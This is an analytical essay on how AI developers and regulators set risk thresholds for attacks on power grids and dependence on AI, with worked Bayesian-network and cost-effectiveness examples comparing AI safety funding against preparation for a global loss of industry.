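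This line could be hard to draw. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. A lawyer could argue that this was an attack without meaningful oversight, or that people still made the main decisions. The answer would depend on which decisions people made, which can't be determined from the share of work AI did.

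Another difficulty is that the damage clause covers only damage to or loss of property, whereas much of the cost of a blackout is work that people could not do. A blackout could cost well over $1 billion without doing $1 billion of property damage. It would then qualify only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The Iberian blackout was linked to eight reported deaths, so even an outage that affects a whole country may fall below the threshold.

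The EU code is broader because developers must look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. METR (2025) reproduces a developer's framework that uses the same four categories plus any others specific to a model's abilities. The code also gives risks to critical infrastructure as an example of what developers should consider. But a developer has considerable freedom to decide that ordinary dependence on its model does not qualify, so the code can only be said to "possibly" cover cases B and C.

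Under the code, developers must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Many blackouts would not count as irreversible, because crews usually restore power within a day.

Size thresholds create another gap in case B. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ and would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A specialist firm's grid-balancing program would probably fall below both thresholds, even though a mistake by that program could black out a city.

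A different part of the EU's AI Act suits case B better. It classifies AI by use and treats AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk, whatever the model's size. The duties for high-risk AI, which have yet to take effect, include human oversight and standards of accuracy. These are closer to what is needed in case B than a test of hacking skill.

### Why slow and systemic risks mostly fall outside

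Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping their lists short. A company with a hundred thresholds would have little time to test any of them well. OpenAI set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms by other means. Google DeepMind (2025) made its definitions more precise to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's social effects.

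A developer also controls only part of a systemic risk. It can refuse to help someone write malware, but it can't make a food distributor keep staff who know how to plan deliveries by hand. That seems to be the responsibility of the distributor or its regulators.

Slow harm also leaves time to respond. If dependence on AI began to cause trouble, firms could train staff and governments could change the law. An engineered pandemic would allow much less time, so it makes sense to prepare for one in advance.

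The argument about time is the weakest of these, because a slow change helps only if someone is watching it. In case C, the danger grows while the services work well, and then they suddenly stop.

Difficulty of measurement is also not a decisive reason to leave out a threshold for dependence on AI. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but keeps it because the danger is important. Dependence may be easier to measure. A provider could count how many hospitals, power companies and food distributors use its service, and ask how long each could operate without it.

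Financial regulators already use this kind of measure. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they can designate a technology company as critical because of how many banks and insurers rely on it, and then supervise it directly. A similar rule for AI would apply to a model that thousands of essential firms used, even if its capabilities were mediocre, and could exempt a highly capable model that nobody depended on. Such a rule would suit case C much better than a capability threshold.

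Dividing responsibility between AI developers and power companies is sensible, because developers are well placed to test models for dangerous skills and power companies are well placed to practise working without AI. It leaves a gap, however, because neither can see how much of the economy relies on the same few services.

### The $100 billion trigger

Even for case A, someone has to decide how large an attack should be before an AI system that makes it possible needs costly safeguards. GovAI argues that a $100 billion attack on the US grid is a poor trigger for safeguards designed against that scenario, and that a $10 billion attack may be more useful. The argument has four premises:

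- An attack of this size needs many skills at once, so there is no single ability to test for.
- The most capable states may already have the capacity, and fear of retaliation restrains them outside active conflict, so AI's effect on this part of the risk is unclear.
- AI that let less skilled attackers cause $100 billion of damage would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields.
- A $10 billion attack is considerably easier.

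The premise about many skills holds for most existing tests, which measure one skill at a time. If AI agents became able to coordinate such an attack, developers could test for that ability, but a realistic test would need copies of dozens of different networks, which would be hard to build.

The premise about states holds mainly in peacetime, and the premise about worse dangers elsewhere needs two further assumptions. One is that those dangers would arrive no later than the danger to the grid. OpenAI's experience offers mixed evidence for this. The company treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, seven months before it did so in cybersecurity, but its first Critical model reached that level in cybersecurity. This suggests that developers should not rely on abilities in different fields rising together, though it doesn't prove that hacking skill has moved ahead, because the levels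 are not equally demanding across fields.

The other assumption is that safeguards against the worse danger would also protect the grid. Some would, such as security that keeps criminals from stealing a model, or monitoring that stops an agent from acting without permission. But a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not block questions about a substation. The assumption is therefore a good reason to forgo an extra safeguard only where general ones already exist, and not where the only safeguards are specific to biology.

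A smaller attack is a more practical trigger. At GovAI's implied cost of $1,000 for each person who loses power for a week, $10 billion corresponds to a week-long blackout for 10 million people. If attackers needed to break into ten networks instead of 100, with a 2% chance of discovery at each, their chance of going unnoticed would be 82% instead of 13%, so a much less capable AI might be enough to make the attack feasible. Developers could also build a realistic test more easily with ten networks than with 100, and a warning at this level would come before AI could support the larger attack.

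A lower trigger would affect more models, and safeguards against hacking also obstruct people who defend networks. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. The smaller scenario also doesn't fit OpenAI's criteria well, because $10 billion is far below its figure for severe harm and more states could probably already cause that much damage. A company that followed GovAI's advice would have to lower its definition of severe harm or justify the threshold by the number of deaths.

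A compromise would attach different duties to the two levels. The ability to support a $10 billion attack could trigger better testing, restricted access and a warning to power companies. Pausing development would require stronger evidence, such as the kind of general hacking skill that led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical. This would keep GovAI's main insight, that a threshold should be low enough to give a useful warning, without making the most expensive safeguards depend on one uncertain scenario.

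### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues think many cyber thresholds rely too much on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence. Their survey of company frameworks shows how much the wording varies. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. That description is unusually specific, but people could still disagree about whether a 10% chance is substantial.

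One proposal is to use Bayesian networks to estimate the risk itself. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it affects. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, the rules of probability determine how much to change the other estimates. This lets researchers combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement in one calculation.

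To illustrate how this could work for case A, with invented numbers, suppose we want to predict whether criminals will cause a $10 billion blackout in the coming year. That depends on whether a new AI model gives them substantial help and whether power companies have strong defences.

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives substantial help | 1% | 5% |
| The model gives little help | 0.2% | 1% |

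Before any tests, analysts think there is a 30% chance that the model gives substantial help and a 60% chance that the defences are strong. Weighting the four figures by these chances gives a risk of about 1.1% a year. Suppose regulators have set 1.5% as the highest acceptable risk.

The developer then gives the model a test of attack planning. Models that would give substantial help pass it 90% of the time, and the others pass 30% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 30 would give substantial help, and 27 of those would pass. Of the other 70, 21 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 27 in 48 chance, or 56%, of giving substantial help. This raises the estimated risk to about 1.7% a year, which crosses the threshold.

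Now suppose an inspection shows that power companies have improved their security, and the chance of strong defences rises from 60% to 80%. The risk falls to about 1.2%, below the threshold, although the model has not changed. Under a threshold based only on the planning test, the model would still need the same safeguards. The network also shows that governments can reduce the risk either by restricting the model or by strengthening the grid.

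The example also shows that the decision could depend on a guess, which is the method's main weakness. If the 5% in the table should be 10%, the final estimate rises from 1.2% to 1.7% and crosses the threshold again. Nobody has observed enough large attacks on power grids to know which figure is right. A developer that wanted to release a model would also have a reason to prefer the lower number.

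Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is common enough that researchers can compare their estimates with what happens and revise the network as attackers change their methods. Both are much harder for a week-long blackout, because no hacker has ever caused one.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a company's existing decision also depends on guesses, which are harder to see. In a Bayesian network, a critic can identify the figure that most affects the result, argue for a different one and recalculate. For rare disasters, a regulator could require developers to publish a range of results and get outsiders to choose the most important inputs. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the decision is fairly secure. If the range crosses it, as in the example, the regulator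 has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

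## Comparing risks to decide where money goes

A company can use a capability threshold to decide when an AI system needs extra safeguards. A donor or government with a limited budget has to choose between risks, for example by deciding whether to fund AI safety research or preparations for a very long blackout. To choose, it needs some estimate of how much good the next dollar would do in each area.

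### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who want to prevent global catastrophes often compare problems by three qualities. Importance is the expected effect of a risk on the long-term future. Tractability is how easily people can make progress against it, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. Their product gives the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

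Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that has $1 billion.

Denkenberger and colleagues assume that every doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total spent so far, so a dollar does 300 times as much good after $100,000 of spending as after $30 million. The assumption is reasonable if people do the cheapest and most useful work first. It fits less well for projects that achieve little until they are nearly complete, such as a radio network, which is of little use with only one station.

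They judge that advanced AI is the more important risk but that the loss of industry is far more neglected. These judgements favour different priorities, so a donor needs to know how much the risks differ in importance and neglect.

### A colour scale

Estimates of a risk's importance usually start from its probability. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) argue in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* that probability alone is a poor guide. Humanity can die out only once, so nobody can count how often it happens. Estimating each risk separately ignores how one disaster can make another more likely. The probability of nuclear war also doesn't show how likely such a war is to kill everyone, or whether it could be prevented.

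They propose six colours instead, modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. Each colour has a matching level of response.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction within 100 years | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
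| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | Uncontrolled AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy organised around survival | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962, but larger |

The bands are wide because the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of an asteroid, where a 5% chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same action as a 25% chance, although the two would get different colours if the impact were extinction-level. They rate AI red, and would rate it purple if people could be sure that human-level AI would arrive within a century and would probably be harmful. The first condition looks much closer to being met in 2026 than it did in 2017, but the second is still disputed.

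The scale does not include the loss of industry, but figures from the 2021 study can be used to place it. The study's two models estimate the chance of a worldwide loss at 0.09% and 0.3% a year, or about 9% and 26% over a century. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that one collapse of civilisation in ten becomes an existential catastrophe, which gives a chance of existential catastrophe of 0.9% or 2.6% over the century. Both figures are orange on the scale, the same colour as nuclear war. Using one colour for estimates that differ threefold is helpful in a public warning but not in setting a budget.

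The scale has a larger weakness when nobody knows the probability, as with AI. Experts then choose the colour by how much action they think the risk requires, so a minister who used the scale to decide how much to spend would be relying on the experts' opinion about that same question. The scale also leaves out costs, and a cheap measure against a green risk could do more good per dollar than an expensive one against a red risk. Turchin and Denkenberger leave tractability and neglectedness to future work.

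The colour can also depend on how broad a category is. When Turchin and Denkenberger presented the scale on an online forum, a reader objected to its yellow rating for global warming because some warming is almost certain to cause problems this century. The rating makes sense only for severe warming.

### The programme and the two models

The 2021 study compares AI safety research with a specific programme to prepare for a loss of industry. The programme would help people stay alive and cooperate after the power fails, partly by growing food without industry. It would not protect the grid, because shielding it worldwide against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $100 billion.

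The programme includes a backup radio network of 4,000 receivers and ten stations that can transmit across oceans, all with their own power. Denkenberger and colleagues put its cost at $5 million and calculate that 80% of the world's people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, about a day's journey without a vehicle. The rest of the money would pay for government plans and for written instructions for tasks such as making water safe and converting a car for an animal to pull. The instructions would be tested on untrained people.

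The study compares this programme with further research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well as people), after $3 billion has been spent on that research. It measures both by the share of humanity's future potential that each dollar saves. To allow for uncertainty, a computer drew a value for each input from a range and combined the values, repeating this up to 32,000 times.

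Model 1 rests largely on Denkenberger's estimates and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Model 2 uses estimates by Sandberg, another of the four authors. The table gives averages, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million (10–70) | $50 million (5–150) |
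| Years it remains effective | 25 (10–50) | 20 (5–50) |
| Yearly chance of a global loss of industry | 0.3% (0.01–1%) | 0.09% (0.05–0.15%) |
| Future potential lost as a result | 16% (3–30%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| Share of that loss the programme avoids | 40% | 3% (1–5%) |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry | 3% (0.1–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–1%) |

In model 1, the loss of a tenth of the world's industry contributes about as much to the result as a global loss, because the smaller loss is more likely. In model 2 it contributes much less, so the result for global loss alone is a good approximation of the full result.

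### Working model 2 by hand

A global loss of industry has a 0.09% chance of happening each year and would destroy 7% of humanity's future potential. The programme avoids 3% of that damage, works for 20 years and costs $50 million. The saving per dollar is therefore:

0.0009 × 0.07 × 0.03 × 20 ÷ 50,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000000076

The whole programme would save about one part in 26,000 of humanity's future potential. The average dollar spent on preparation would save about 8 parts in 10 trillion, which is well within the study's range of 0.08 to 50 parts in 10 trillion for each dollar spent on AI safety.

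Whether a dollar is spent early or late matters more than the average good done per dollar. At the time of the study, people had spent less than $100,000 on this kind of preparation. In model 2, the next dollar would do about 70 times as much good as the average one. That is more than 500 parts in 10 trillion, ten times the top of the range for AI safety. The last dollar would do about a sixth as much good as the average one, or slightly more than 1 part in 10 trillion, which is close to the middle of the AI range when measured by ratios.

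The published results follow the same pattern. The percentages below are the probabilities, under the models, that a dollar does more good when spent on preparation than on AI safety. The multiples compare the average benefits of the two.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | Over 99%; 5,000 times the benefit | 99%; 20 times |
| The average one | 95%; 100 times | 76%; 0.2 times |
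| The last one | 88%; 20 times | 50%; 0.05 times |

In model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation is more likely than not to do more good than one spent on AI safety, but its expected benefit is only a fifth as large. The estimates for AI safety vary far more, and a small chance of an enormous benefit raises their average. A donor who wants the best chance of choosing the better option could therefore fund the whole preparation programme, while one who wants the highest expected benefit should stop funding it much earlier.

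Under the study's rule for diminishing returns, if the next dollar spent on preparation after $100,000 is 20 times as good as a dollar for AI safety, the two become equal once spending on preparation reaches about $2 million. In model 1, they become equal at about $500 million. In both models, the first dollar does more good if spent on preparation, but the amount to spend before the two are equal differs by a factor of 250.

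With the average values for a global loss, model 1 gives about 210 times as much benefit per dollar as model 2. The largest contributor to that gap is the share of the damage that the programme would avoid, which is 40% in model 1 and 3% in model 2, a factor of 13. The difference in the yearly chance of disaster contributes a factor of only a little over three. A realistic trial of the instructions and radios would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than better forecasts of solar storms.

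All these figures measure effects on the distant future, which some donors discount or ignore. As an illustration, if a global loss of industry would kill half of the world's 8.3 billion people and the programme would save 3% of them, model 2's other inputs give an average of $22 per life saved. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate between $16 and $12,000 per life saved for AI safety. The case for preparation therefore does not depend entirely on the value of future generations, though it still depends on a very uncertain probability.

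### How far to trust the comparison

The study has a conflict of interest. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that had done nearly all the earlier preparation the study counts and would be a natural recipient of new money. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that two of the four authors had also published on AI safety and that they sought outside opinions. They also adapted an existing model of AI safety in ways that roughly doubled the estimated benefit of AI safety work, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to favor their own cause.

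The outside opinions are the weakest evidence. The people in the poll had just heard a presentation on the subject, and they chose from broad ranges instead of giving exact figures. Half of them said a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's future potential by between 10% and 100%, and the model used 30% for every such answer. The 40% figure for the programme's effectiveness also comes from this poll, and is based on a comparison of people's answers with and without $30 million of preparation.

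How neglected a problem is depends on which spending counts as relevant. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that organic farming and projects to build simple machinery might already have contributed tens of millions of dollars' worth of useful work. If $10 million of that counted, the rule for diminishing returns would make the next dollar 100 times less valuable. In model 2, that dollar would go from being 20 times as valuable as a dollar spent on AI safety to 0.2 times as valuable. They respond that some very cheap and useful steps remain undone, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to governments and radio owners.

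Spending on AI safety has grown since 2021. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists funders that together expect to give nearly $1.9 billion in 2026, up from less than $600 million in 2025, though some money may be counted twice. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Its chief executive confirmed in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that its spending across all causes had already more than doubled. If the total for AI safety rose from $3 billion to $6 billion, the next dollar there would do half as much good, which would strengthen the case for preparation.

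Progress in AI, by contrast, weakens the case for preparation, because it makes the danger from AI more pressing and may shorten the period in which preparation matters. Suppose a donor doubles the estimated benefit of AI safety research and expects AI to transform the world within five years, so that only five of the programme's 20 years count. In model 2, the advantage of spending the next dollar on preparation rather than AI safety research then falls from 20 times to 2.5 times. The first small grants still look worthwhile, but the rest of the programme looks much worse.

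The study also treats AI as an independent risk, although it mentions that cyberattacks could disable grids and that people might cut off electricity to stop a dangerous AI. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a global loss of industry, the benefit of preparing for that loss would double too. But if AI safety research prevented some of those attacks, its benefits should also include the blackouts avoided. Linking the two risks could therefore favour either preparation or AI safety research, depending on how much of the danger to industry comes from AI and how much of that danger the research could remove.

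To address doubts about their inputs, Denkenberger and colleagues set the most influential ones to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, one after another, until the next dollar did more good on AI safety. This took seven changes in model 1 and four in model 2. The hand calculation for model 2 gives a similar answer. Cutting the programme's life to five years, the yearly chance to 0.05% and the damage avoided to 1% divides the benefit by about 22, enough to cancel the twentyfold advantage. The published table lists the fourth change as a cost of $5 million, which is the optimistic end of the range and may be a misprint.

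This is a good reply to anyone who doubts a single number, but it is less convincing if the ranges are too narrow. In Model 2, the yearly chance of disaster varies only threefold, although the study cites estimates for severe solar storms that differ by orders of magnitude. The test also covers only the next dollar spent, and Denkenberger and colleagues accept that uncertainty about the models would lower their confidence. Their results support spending a few million dollars on cheap preparations and trials much more strongly than they support funding the full programme.

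### Recent rankings by experts

Rankings of AI risks usually cover only importance. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy, but judged severity only for those they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each risk.

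For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies took no new measures:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
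|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

The highest risks differ too little to justify funding one ahead of another. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competitive dynamics. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

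These estimates are probably too high. The experts were not proven forecasters, some had put themselves forward, and people may worry most about the risks they study. They gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this because the risks are likely to be correlated and some categories overlap.

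The threshold also rules out a direct comparison with the 2021 study, because a loss of $100 billion falls far short of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, let alone a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, so their ranking cannot show where a dollar would do the most good.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of dangers and surveys people from government, business and academia. It ranks harm from AI 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, up from sixth the year before. Disruption of critical infrastructure ranks 22nd over two years and 23rd over ten. The World Economic Forum suggests that some respondents counted harm from AI under armed conflict or misinformation, which may partly explain its low two-year rank.

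### How categories alter a ranking

In Case A, attackers use AI to black out a region. In the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking, this attack could fall under cyber insecurity (ranked sixth), disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm from AI. A government that funded risks in order of rank might treat the attack as urgent or almost ignore it, depending on the category.

Merging or splitting categories can also change the order. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and the closely related loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6%. A single category for these two would have come first unless more than about 17% of the experts had chosen both. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes everything from national weapons programmes to individuals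 using ordinary AI tools, and would probably rank lower if it were split.

The study's list of economic sectors groups power companies with shops and transport. The study uses the loss of electricity only as a measure of severity, giving "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Taken literally, that would include the Iberian blackout of 2025, although the same level requires more than a million deaths when experts judge physical harm.

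Overreliance on AI, the category closest to case C, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' main concerns. Different people answered the two questions, because only specialists in a risk rated its severity. Neither ranking is much evidence of what would happen if hospitals, hauliers and power companies all lost the same service, because the category is mostly about individual users.

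A funder can reduce these problems by comparing protective measures instead of categories of risk. Suppose the 0.09% yearly chance of a global loss of industry in model 2 came equally from solar storms, nuclear weapons and AI-assisted attacks. Backup radios and tested instructions would help after any of them, so the benefit would be the full 8 parts in 10 trillion per dollar. A fund that dealt only with AI would count a third of that benefit, and might reject a programme that a fund covering all three causes would support.
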